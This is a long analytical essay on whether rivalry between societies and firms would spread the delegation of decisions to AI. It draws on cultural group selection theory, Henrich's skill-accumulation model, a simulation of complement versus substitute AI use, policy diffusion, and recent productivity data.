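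A company in Avel that copied Boren's approvals on its own would lose its impatient suppliers. Avel's government could prevent this by requiring every company to adopt them on the same day. The simulations leave this out because people in them change one at a time. Legislation can therefore make copying between societies easier than it is in the simulations, if the government wants to copy.

A shared shock can also move a whole society at once. Boyd and colleagues suggest that defeat in the Second World War turned Japan from a militaristic morality towards a more pacifist one, and that Japanese victories at Midway and in the Coral Sea might have had the opposite effect. A disaster or a striking success with AI could likewise push a society towards one custom, even if the outcome owed much to luck.

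Boyd and colleagues have the better case for large societies. They point to neighbouring peoples of a few thousand who live only kilometres apart yet have different moral systems and cannot understand each other's languages. New norms can also take over a group in less than a generation. Boyd and colleagues accept that Lehmann's models may suit cooperation on a smaller scale. Which assumption fits AI is less clear. Companies may learn quickly from local competitors, but migration mixes societies, and a multinational that runs the same system in Avel and Boren brings foreign practice into both every day.

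### Do people copy customs or design them?

Smith questions whether the psychology behind many models of cultural group selection is realistic. If people conform to the majority or punish every breach of a norm, groups can get stuck with customs they did not choose for their effects. Smith argues that people are more calculating. In economic games where players could learn from one another, they tended to copy the highest earners, who were the most selfish, and cooperation often fell. People also seem to punish selectively, when punishment is likely to make others treat them better later. Boyd and colleagues cite experiments in which people favour the majority's choice, but Smith finds little sign of such conformity in decisions about cooperation.

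Smith proposes instead that people design institutions to serve their own interests. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their fishing grounds. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They did this without being outcompeted by a rival village or copying the system from one. Water users in California likewise devised rules to stop overuse of a groundwater basin. Surrounding districts later borrowed those rules, and Smith accepts that this borrowing could count as cultural group selection.

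Smith also doubts that punishment can sustain just any custom. People in 60 cultures held very similar views of what is moral, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. But Smith concedes that societies with ruinous norms may already have disappeared, which weakens this evidence.

In this critique, Smith still accepts that larger, better organised groups have displaced others throughout history, and that cooperative groups should prosper in competition whether they designed their institutions or inherited them. Some versions of the theory don't need conformity or an instinct to punish. In these, rivalry between groups sustains institutions that take a lot of resources to run, which would probably become simpler and use fewer resources if the rivals disappeared.

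Because people can design their society's rules deliberately, a society harmed by delegating decisions to AI could restore human control before it loses ground to a rival, and a society that would benefit could delegate without a foreign example. Selection between societies would then matter less. But the people who shape the rules may not share the society's losses. Alanya's fishermen all depended on the same fish, so a rule that saved the stock also served each of them. By contrast, a company that can move its headquarters from Boren to Avel has less to lose if the rules it lobbies for harm Boren.

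## What happens when AI use is put into a group selection model?

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated people who use AI in different ways and copy one another. When anyone could copy anyone else, people came to let AI do most of their work, even though this slowed the growth of everyone's skill. When they copied mainly members of their own group, lighter use of AI could spread. The simulation is about creative skill, so applying it to governments requires several further assumptions.

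### How skill accumulates

Henrich (2004) built the underlying model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why the people of Tasmania lost technology after rising seas separated them from Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. They stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago, and when Europeans arrived their toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that a small, isolated population produces too few outstanding craftspeople for others to learn from.

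In each round of the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, because copying is hard, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the example for the next round. A round can be a season or a human generation. The average gain in skill per round is:

gain = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, α is the usual copying error and β is the spread of results around it. A larger error slows progress, but a wider spread speeds it up because everyone can learn from an unusually good result and ignore the bad ones. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and 1,000 learners, average skill rises by 2.74 points per round. If everyone made exactly the same mistake, β would be 0 and skill would fall by one point per round.

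Zhong and colleagues concede that researchers have cited this model more than they have tested it.

### Complement and substitute use

Zhong and colleagues compare two ways of writing an essay with AI. In complement use, the writer asks for suggestions and then writes the essay. In substitute use, the writer asks for a finished essay and at most edits it. They assume that both uses reduce the copying error and narrow the spread, and that substitute use has a larger effect on each.

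The table uses the settings of their first experiment. The last two columns follow from Henrich's model.

| | Error (α) | Spread (β) | Average learner's distance below the best example | Gain per round if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Learners who use AI as a substitute get closest to the best example, but a population of them improves only half as fast because it rarely produces a better example to copy.

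People in the simulation also copy one another's way of using AI. Each meets another person at random and switches to that person's way with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is how much more skilled the other person is. The probability is 50% if they are equally skilled and about 85% if the other is 0.17 points ahead, which is the average gap between substitute and complement users who learn from the same example.

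In a single mixed population, both kinds of AI user did better than people without AI, but substitute use always won out over complement use. Changing the learning settings altered only how quickly this happened.

Zhong and colleagues compared the long-run effects in two separate modeled populations, one that started with 10% complement users and one that started with 10% substitute users. The substitute population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 rounds.

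### Why group boundaries matter

Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started with no AI users, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned their skill from the best person in their own group. When choosing how to use AI, they compared themselves with a member of their own group 85% of the time and with anyone in the population 15% of the time. Complement use gradually spread through all three groups. Without boundaries between groups, substitute use took over.

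A simplified version of the run shows why. Suppose one group of 333 people has fully adopted complement use and another has fully adopted substitute use, with the effects in the table above. The best person in each group starts with 10 points. Henrich's formula gives these averages:

| Round | Complement group | Substitute group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
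| 10 | 29.6 | 19.5 |

The substitute group leads in round 1, when both groups copy equally good examples. It falls behind in round 2 because its own best person is now less skilled. This reversal took 18 rounds in the full simulation, probably because nine in ten people started without AI and kept producing varied results until they switched.

Suppose a single substitute user joins the complement group in time for round 10. She copies the same excellent neighbour as everyone else, makes a smaller error and averages 29.7 points. The others see that she does slightly better and start to copy her. She benefits from the variety they supply, which shrinks as they copy her. In a population without boundaries, such comparisons happen everywhere from the first round, so no group stays with complement use long enough to get ahead.

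Boundaries make these early encounters rare. In the first round of the three-group simulation, members of the complement group would have about 11 encounters with substitute users if everyone mixed freely, but only one or two with the boundaries.

Once the complement group is ten points ahead, contact between the groups helps complement use spread, because almost anyone from the substitute group who meets a member of the complement group will copy them. It could not spread between groups that never met. Converts still learn from the best person in their own, less skilled group, however, and average 19.3 points against their neighbours' 19.5. Complement use therefore needs repeated contact with outsiders to become established in the substitute group.

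### How strong must the boundaries be?

Complement use won in the illustrated run, which had an in-group share of 85%. But when Zhong and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times at different shares, it spread across the population only above about 90%. At lower shares it sometimes rose by chance before substitute use displaced it, so the win at 85% may have been luck. The illustrated run and the repeated simulations also used different settings. The shares listed for testing go from 70% to 90% and then 99%, too widely spaced to locate the threshold precisely.

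For the illustrated run, the text gives a 20% reduction in copying error for both uses of AI, which is probably a misprint. If the errors were equal and only the spread differed, substitute users would do worse on average than complement users and could not have taken over the mixed population. A caption for the repeated runs gives reductions of 20% for complement use and 30% for substitute use, which fits the results better.

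A bigger problem is that complement use in these runs narrows the spread by 40% or 50% while reducing the error by only 20%. According to Henrich's formula, AI use that narrows the spread by a larger percentage than it reduces the error always slows skill growth in a population that was gaining skill without it. So a group that refused AI would have improved faster than the complement group, if it could have kept AI users from spreading within it. Competition between groups selected the less harmful of two uses of AI rather than the practice under which skill grew fastest.

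For difficult skills, losing variety can reverse progress. If the error is three times the spread, a population without AI needs only 12 learners to keep improving. If people use AI as a substitute, and this reduces the error by 30% and the spread by 75% as in the repeated runs, the population needs about 2,500. A smaller population would lose skill every round, much as happened in Tasmania. Zhong and colleagues call this danger "cultural collapse".

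### Does AI make people's work more alike?

Most experiments find that using AI makes people's ideas and choices less diverse. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced results that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of people's ideas. The review also covers Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players, in which feedback from AI improved individual play but led players towards the same openings.

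In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on diversity depends heavily on how people use it. They collected short stories and hypotheses about odd events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. Answers taken straight from AI improved quality the most but also reduced diversity the most. When AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more diverse than without AI, while the stories were slightly less diverse. Using five AI models with a range of personas instead of a single model also preserved more diversity in most cases.

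These results support the assumption that substitute use narrows variety more than complement use does. They also suggest that using several different AI systems might counter this narrowing while still leaving the work to AI. But the studies measure how similar the finished works are, whereas β measures how much they vary in quality. A hundred similar stories could still include one much better than the rest.

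The result also depends on how much substitute use narrows the spread. With the first experiment's settings, substitute use is worse for the group than complement use only if the narrowing exceeds 13%. Zhong and colleagues assume 50%. If the true figure were 5%, substitute use would be better for both the individual and the group, and competition between groups would favour it too.

In science, the measured narrowing is fairly small. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, but papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. The 4.63% figure is not directly comparable with β, and it mostly reflects AI from before large language models.

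### What if AI makes the discoveries?

In the simulation, AI helps people approach the best human example but never supplies a better one. Yet real AI systems make discoveries. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AI as an independent source of innovation. They cite a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in which the program AlphaGo's 37th move was unlike anything in human play. Hao and colleagues mention AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices, which speed up AI.

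Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up each round of learning, and that newer AI, or a large population of different models, might remove the limit on variety. In the example with two groups of 333, the complement group gains 2.23 points a round and the substitute group 1.10, so the substitute group would keep pace if AI let it finish rounds about twice as fast. A speed-up of that size is plausible in software, where AI can write and test a new version in minutes, but less likely in schools or pensions, where the results of a change may take years to appear.

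They expect AI to be most useful for problems with a definite solution, such as the structure of a protein, and expect heavy use to be riskier in open-ended work. But once AI finds improvements that people would have missed, a group can lose human variety and still progress faster. Losing variety is therefore plausibly a disadvantage of delegation today, but it is a weak reason to expect competition to limit delegation for long.

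### Other recent models

Zhong and colleagues may be the only researchers so far to have simulated competition between groups that differ in their use of AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to firms that contain both people and AI agents. It splits selection within firms into separate terms for people and AI agents, and adds terms for how each affects the other. This offers a way to organise measurements, but doesn't predict whether firms that delegate more will outcompete others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who imitate those with more successful AI assistants, but reshuffles them into temporary groups with no lasting practices of their own.

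Other models study a single population and identify further ways AI use might harm a society. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) consider AI that gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. People work in pairs and share the benefits. In one example, everyone's payoff is 2.5 when people do the work themselves. After AI arrives, half of them switch to it because it takes less effort, and everyone's payoff falls to 2.25. A society that kept AI out of such work would be better off than neighbours that used it, although the model does not include other societies. The result depends on the assumption that AI's work is never better than a person's.

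Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion about knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. If AI advice is accurate enough, people may stop making the effort that also adds to shared knowledge, and that knowledge eventually disappears. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects to their assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself.

Some theoretical work also supports letting people overrule AI. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates people who can either study a changing environment themselves or learn more easily from an AI system that reflects the population's average. So many people choose the AI that the population ends up no better adapted than if everyone had learned alone. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), later simulations avoid this result when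 people can override the AI and learn for themselves after its advice fails.

### From essays to governments

Policy can improve much as craft skills do. Suppose Boren's ports each set their own fees, and one discovers that a discount for night arrivals shortens the queues. The others can copy it. Delegation reduces this kind of variety only if a society lets its AI make the same choice everywhere. If a single AI system sets every fee in Avel by the same rule, nobody may ever try the discount. But Avel could tell the system to try different fees at different ports, and the system could then test more ideas than Boren's officials would.

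Heavy use of AI for creative work also differs from maximal delegation. A writer who submits an AI's essay still decides to submit it, and can write the next one herself. People in the simulation can always change how they use AI, so its results cannot show what a society gains or loses by permanently giving up that ability.

The in-group share may be high for some decisions and low for others. Boren's judges probably learn mostly from other judges in Boren, while its shipping companies watch their foreign competitors closely. The simulation also assumes a single AI system that affects every group the same way. If Avel and Boren buy the same system, it may make them more alike, which would lower F_ST and weaken selection between them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that replacing local AI systems with one global system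 makes people worse informed about at least one aspect of the world. Separate national systems could therefore preserve useful local knowledge and the differences between societies.

The case for variety is stronger in larger societies. In Henrich's formula, the gap between complement and substitute use grows from 1.4 points a round among 1,000 learners to 3.5 among 10 million, if all of them can find and copy the best example. The inequality and simulations in Zhong and colleagues' paper agree with the formula, although a remark in its supplement suggests the opposite. The gap cannot be converted into a yearly growth advantage, because a point of skill has no fixed value in output and a round has no fixed length.

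Groups in the simulation also compete only by being copied. They can't go bankrupt, lose a war or run out of people, so the complement group can trail for 18 rounds and still survive until its advantage appears. But if Avel's faster port took most of the shipping in the first few years, Boren could lose the revenue that pays its officials before their greater variety of ideas produced anything better.

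## How fast does competition between societies spread a trait today?

The speed of selection matters as well as its direction, because a society can lose before its advantages appear. Speed depends mostly on what happens to the societies that lose. They may cease to exist, shrink relative to their rivals, or copy the winners, which can take anywhere from a few years to many centuries.

### Replacing rival societies

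Some of the best measurements of how often groups die out come from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995), in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, used ethnographers' records of warfare there to calculate what share of local groups died out in each 25-year generation. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans did. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that the rates for other peoples on the island ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. (*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same research for a lower figure, 10%.)

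A clan could die out without most of its members dying. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that most people survived a defeat, fled and joined other groups. There they faced pressure to adopt their hosts' customs, so the defeated clan's customs could disappear with it.

Suppose one group in a hundred has a custom that keeps it from dying out, while 16.7% of the other groups die out in each generation. If the survivors fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers, the odds of the custom (the number of groups with it divided by the number without it) grow by a factor of 1/0.833, or 1.2, per generation. With 25-year generations, the custom would take about 630 years to spread from 1% of groups to half, and about 930 years to reach 90%. Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a custom that helped the group would take 500 to 1,000 years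 to spread to most groups.

Extinction would spread a custom more slowly in practice, because few customs make a group invulnerable. If groups with the custom died out half as often as the others, it would take about 1,200 years to reach half of all groups. The New Guinea records contain little about which customs the winning clans had, so they are evidence of how fast selection could work but not of what it favoured. Richerson and colleagues find a clearer example in southern Sudan, where the marriage payments of the Nuer helped hold together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore field more fighters, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory.

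Competition can be fierce among small groups and weak among the larger groups they belong to. Turchin notes that New Guinea's clans fought mainly within their own language group. The island still has more than 1,000 languages, so one language group must rarely have displaced another. He attributes this to mountains and thick forest, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of a few languages repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometres.

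States once disappeared almost as often as New Guinea's clans. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, calculates that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as there are now. That is roughly 0.5% of states a year, compared with 0.7% for the median New Guinea people. Since 1945, states have very rarely been eliminated by force. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up from within.

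Conquest of territory has declined too, though researchers disagree about how much. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimated in 2017 that a state's yearly risk of losing territory to conquest had fallen from 1.33% before 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to seize small areas remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. Attackers now tend to choose thinly populated places without a garrison and hope the owner will not go to war over them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a far larger attempt, and Fazal warned that year that the future of the norm against conquest depended on how the war ended.

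Replacement would be slow even if states began disappearing at the old rate again. If one state in two hundred disappeared each year, and all of them had kept people in charge, delegation would still take about 900 years to spread from 1% of states to half. An average rate can hide sudden change, though. Germany overran most of mainland Europe in about two years, and an army with a decisive advantage from AI might do something similar. But other governments would probably anticipate the advantage and copy it, as in Dafoe's comparison with wind tunnels, and the spread would then not depend on how often states die.

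### Outgrowing them

A society can gain on its rivals without taking anything from them. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* treats economic gain as one way in which a trait can help a group survive and multiply. The effect of a growth advantage is easy to calculate. Let D be the total output of societies that delegate and R the output of all the others. If D grows at a yearly rate g and R at a yearly rate h, compounded continuously, then after t years:

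D/R = (D₀/R₀) × e^((g − h)t)

D₀ and R₀ are the starting values, and g − h is the growth advantage. D/R is the delegating societies' odds, meaning their share of world output divided by everyone else's. For their share to rise from 1% to 50%, the odds have to grow 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1. The number of years this takes is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the growth advantage.

| Growth advantage | Years from 1% to 50% of output | Years from 1% to 90% | Years from 25% to 50% |
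|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 460 | 679 | 110 |
| 5 points | 92 | 136 | 22 |
| 15 points | 31 | 45 | 7 |
| 30 points | 15 | 23 | 4 |

China provides a rough historical comparison. Adjusted for price differences, its share of world output rose from about 2% in 1980 to almost a fifth in the early 2020s, which means it grew 5 to 6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. Few large countries have ever gained so quickly, and much of the gain came from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. China's rise didn't require other countries to become like it, or even to stop growing.

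The calculation assumes the advantage lasts. If Boren and the others copied Avel after ten years, a lead of 15 points would have raised Avel's share from 1% to only 4.3%. With the same temporary lead, an economy that began with a quarter of world output would end up with 60%. A brief advantage would therefore matter much more if one of the largest economies delegated first than if a small port state did.

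Even if every group that died out lacked the custom, the median extinction rate in New Guinea would spread it only as fast as a growth advantage of 0.7 points would. The rate at which states disappeared before 1945 would be equivalent to an advantage of 0.5 points. Any lasting economic advantage above 0.7 points would spread the custom faster than the wars of either period.

The result also depends on what one counts. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts its members' use of technology, number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years because families are large and most children stay. The US population grows by about 0.5% a year. If both rates continued, which is unlikely, the Amish would be half of the US population in a little over 200 years. Restricting technology has not stopped the Amish from growing, but they do not have to defend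 themselves because the United States does it for them. A state that refused AI might have no such protector.

### Copying them

Copying can be much faster, because nobody has to lose a war or wait for decades of compound growth. Boyd and Richerson modelled the process in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002). Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, describes their example of drinking. Some people drink because they give too little weight to the later harm. In a village of puritans, the neighbours' disapproval makes drinking less attractive, so fewer people drink and the village does better. Puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so each village tends to keep whichever norm is already common.

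The puritan norm can spread because people in a tolerant village sometimes copy a successful person from the puritan village next door. At first these converts don't fit in. Once there are enough of them, the people who are still tolerant face most of the disapproval, and the rest of the village changes too. Other villages nearby then start to copy it.

Collins doubts that this counts as group selection, since the norm finishes spreading within the second village by benefiting the individuals who adopt it. He is right that individual advantage causes much of the spread, which is why the process is fast. But the puritan norm starts spreading in the second village only because the first village is doing better, so a difference between groups still determines which norm spreads.

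In the model, beneficial norms that arose in different groups can also combine in one group. This matters for maximal delegation because a society can copy only part of it. If Boren copies Avel voluntarily, it can adopt the one-hour clearance and keep its courts' power to release a container, whereas Avel could impose all its arrangements at once if it conquered Boren.

*Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions* (Hanes and Waring, 2017) reports when several practices spread through Maine's blueberry industry. After a maggot infestation in 1923, other states threatened to ban Maine's berries. The state's canners adopted a washing process that removed infested fruit, and almost all of them were using it by 1929. Growers adopted new practices more slowly. Dusting with insecticide at the right time of year became widespread only around 1940, and burning whole fields on a single cycle,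 which left the flies nothing to eat, became widespread only in the 1970s.

If each practice rose from 1% to 90% of businesses over those periods, its odds grew at a rate equivalent to a growth advantage of about 110 points for washing, 40 for dusting and 14 for burning. Hanes and Waring explain the difference by who benefited. A canner who sold clean, inspected berries took customers from one who did not, whatever other canners did. But when a grower killed the flies in his own field, they soon returned if his neighbours did nothing, and burning at the same time as a neighbour could mean giving up part of a crop.

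Public institutions took longer still. Federal money for agricultural research stations had been available since 1887, but Maine's blueberry industry had no experimental farm until the 1940s. In 1932 two canners asked the state university to take over a small federal laboratory that was closing, but the trustees refused because of their budget and the legislature did not help. The industry got its farm after the 1944 harvest, which was about a fifth the size of the previous one. Waring and Acheson describe a similar delay among Maine's lobster fishermen, who had suffered since the 1950s from a race to set more traps. Bills for a state-wide limit failed for decades because regions wanted different numbers, until a 1995 law let seven zones set their own.

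Delegating cargo clearance to AI is like the canners' washing process, because a port that does it gains at once and its rivals can see why. Giving AI the final say over a constitution is more like founding an institution, because many people have to agree to it and nobody can try it out alone.

### Why governments copy one another

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments "policy diffusion". *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four causes: competition, learning, coercion and emulation. Boren is responding to competition if it automates its port because ships are leaving for Avel. It is learning if its officials study Avel's results and conclude that the system works. It is being coerced if a lender or a powerful ally makes automation a condition of its help. It is emulating Avel if its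 ministers copy the system because they think a modern government delegates to AI, without much evidence that it helps.

Copying between societies favours policies that work only to the extent that competition and learning drive it. Emulation can spread a useless policy around the world, and coercion spreads whatever powerful states prefer. These four pressures are hard to tell apart because governments under any of them tend to explain their decisions as learning. If forty governments gave AI control of their customs services within five years, that would be good evidence of pressure but weak evidence that those governments had gained from the change.

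The spread of independent central banks shows how quickly states can hand over an important decision under outside pressure. An independent central bank sets interest rates without instructions from ministers, who might otherwise cut rates before an election and cause inflation later. The political scientist Sylvia Maxfield counted at least thirty countries that strengthened the legal independence of their central banks between 1990 and 1995.

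Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén (2005), in *Globalization Pressures and the State*, studied 71 countries between 1990 and 2000 and found that those more exposed to foreign trade, foreign investment and loans from international institutions gave their central banks more independence. They also tended to follow their trading partners. The European Union made central bank independence a condition for adopting the euro. Kathleen McNamara (2002), in *Rational Fictions*, argued that the economic case for independence was weaker than its supporters believed, and that governments adopted it largely because it made them look credible to investors.

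A reform that goes from 10% to 90% of countries in 15 years spreads as fast as it would if countries with the reform grew 29 percentage points a year faster than those without it. Copying can therefore spread a reform in a few years when growth or conquest would take generations, even if the reform's benefits are modest or disputed.

But the governments gave central banks only one kind of decision, usually with a goal written into law, and kept the power to appoint governors and change that law. Some have taken back control in practice. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, largely because of disagreements over interest rates. Central bankers are also people, and parliaments can question them. The case supports the prediction that rivalry can spread delegation quickly, but it gives no reason to think that rivalry would push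 governments to delegate so much that they could not reverse it.

### Selection among firms

Firms disappear far more often than states. About 8% of American firms close in a typical year. If every firm that closed had kept people in charge of decisions, closures alone would give firms that delegate to AI a growth advantage of 8 percentage points a year, and their share of all firms would rise from 1% to half in about 55 years. The real effect of closures would be smaller, because most closing firms are small and many close for unrelated reasons, such as the owner's retirement. But delegation could also spread as successful firms expand and others copy them.

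New firms also help a trait spread faster. In the nineteenth-century dye industry, more companies entered and left the market in Germany than in Britain, so German companies tried a wider range of business practices and the market eliminated more of the bad ones. New firms can also start with a new way of working, without having to persuade an existing workforce to change. In the laser industry, companies founded by former employees of older laser companies inherited some of the older companies' abilities.

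Copying between firms has limits, however. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that much of a firm's success comes from unwritten routines and staff skills, which a rival cannot easily buy or imitate. Firms therefore stay different for longer, so growth and bankruptcy have more influence on which traits spread. AI may weaken this barrier because a rival can license the same model in an afternoon, though it may still take years to learn which decisions the model makes well.

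Competition between firms can spread delegation to AI across borders without any government deciding on it. If a shipping line from Avel that lets AI set its prices takes customers from Boren's lines, more of Boren's trade will depend on decisions made by AI. This pressure is strong where customers can switch suppliers, as in freight, advertising or software. It hardly affects a supreme court or a military command, which have no competitors at home and cannot go bankrupt. Delegation is therefore likely to spread fastest in commercial decisions and slowest in the highest political ones, so its early spread is a poor guide to whether societies will ever hand all decisions to AI.

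### Do the conditions for selection hold now?

There are only about two hundred states, and luck matters more when there are few competitors. William Easterly and colleagues found in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993) that countries that grew quickly in one decade often failed to do so in the next, although their policies changed much less. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, countries' average annual growth over a decade has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If Avel alone delegates and thereby gains 1 point a year, there is still a 31% chance that it will grow more slowly than the average country over the decade, and its neighbours could easily conclude that delegation had failed. If it gains 5 points a year, the chance of slower growth than average falls below 1%.

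A 1-point advantage would be easier to see if ten states delegated, since the chance that they would do worse than average as a group would be about 6%. Small advantages therefore spread slowly at first, because compound growth takes a long time and outsiders cannot tell which states are right.

Societies differ in how much they use AI. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 28% of those in the United States had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Weighting the two countries equally gives an F_ST of about 0.13. This difference is larger than the differences of opinion between Pakistan's provinces and much smaller than those between Saudis and Lebanese. On average, 25% of people in richer countries and 14% in poorer ones used generative AI, which gives an F_ST of 0.02.

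These figures count anyone who uses AI, including an American who asks a chatbot for a recipe and delegates no decisions to it. Countries could differ less in delegation than in use if they all use AI mainly for advice, or much more if their laws on delegation differ. Selection between societies would act on how often AI makes decisions that take effect without a person's approval, but no comparable survey of many countries appears to measure this.

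A handful of American and Chinese companies supply most of the leading models. If Avel and Boren buy the same one, Boren can easily copy Avel, because it already has the technology and need only drop the approvals. But if the quality of decisions depends mostly on the model, the two countries will perform similarly, and Boren will have little reason to change.

Shared models can also distort the evidence about risk, which makes selection work less well. Suppose twenty delegating countries use one model with a hidden fault. For years they may all do slightly better than their rivals, and other countries will copy them. When the fault appears, it affects all twenty at once. If they used twenty different models, one country would probably get into trouble early and the rest could learn from it.

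### Has selection between cultures become weak?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures no longer works well. He writes in *Cultural Network Structure* that healthy cultural evolution needs enough variety among cultures, strong enough selection, slow enough drift within each culture, and an environment that does not change too fast. He also sees evidence in biology that selection between species has mattered more than selection within them, because more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs.

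Hanson argues that all four conditions have worsened over the past few centuries. Peasant cultures merged into national ones, and national elites now share much of a single global culture. Wealth, health and peace let societies survive habits that would once have ruined them. Activists change norms deliberately and quickly, while the world economy, which doubles about every twenty years, keeps changing the conditions those norms must adapt to. He regards falling birth rates as one result, and expects other cultures to replace the present civilisation eventually. He thinks AI that could do most human jobs would probably have the same problem.

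Hanson's argument that selection between cultures is weak applies mainly to norms and ideas of status, whose effects take generations to appear. He thinks competition among businesses is the most powerful evolutionary process yet discovered, and that it improves technology and commerce far faster than norms can adapt. Delegating decisions to AI involves both business practices and norms. How a port clears ships is a business practice, and its results appear within weeks. The belief that people should have the final say over their government is a norm. If selection on norms is this weak, rivalry should put little pressure on a society to abandon that belief, and the society might keep it for a long time without a visible penalty.

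The idea of a single global culture is also exaggerated, at least for government. The United States, China, Iran and Denmark differ greatly over who should hold power, even though their elites share tastes. Another reason for doubt is Milner and Solstad's argument that rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology. Governments that feel threatened copy weapons and industries from states whose values they reject, so cultures can compete hard in some respects while selection on their deeper norms remains weak.

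Hanson's condition that the environment changes slowly is the one AI makes hardest to meet. Selection through conquest or ordinary growth takes centuries, and even fast copying between governments takes years, but developers release new models every few months. Boren might spend five years studying Avel's customs system and changing its own laws to match, only to adopt rules designed for software that Avel has already replaced. If each new generation of AI changes which decisions are safe to delegate, a society's success over the past twenty years will be a poor guide to what it should delegate next.

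## How much does a society gain by letting AI decide?

By late 2026, AI could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but economists still struggled to find its effect on national output. Even a clear effect would not show that Avel grows faster than Boren, because both use AI. Avel's advantage is only whatever delegating decisions adds to the benefits of using AI with people in charge. Productivity figures can therefore indicate how large that advantage might be, but they cannot measure it directly.

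### Productivity in countries and firms

FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that US output per worker grew by 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.22% a year since 2010. In the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, it grew by 13.70%, compared with an average of 7.68%. This is one of the sectors that AI should affect first, but it employs only 1.8% of American workers.

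AI probably caused little of the national increase. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of it to factors that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The US national accounts don't list AI separately, so in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimate its effect indirectly from industry data. In their main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust in an alternative version.

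Comparing countries gives only weak evidence of how much a society gains from AI. IPE's *Macro brief* reports that output per hour rose by over 2% in the United States in 2025 and by almost nothing in the eurozone and the UK. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) documents that Americans have also adopted AI more widely than Europeans. But American productivity was pulling ahead of Europe's long before chatbots existed. *Mind the Gap* also compares industries, which is somewhat better evidence, and finds that those that adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years. However, fast-growing industries may have been quicker to adopt AI.

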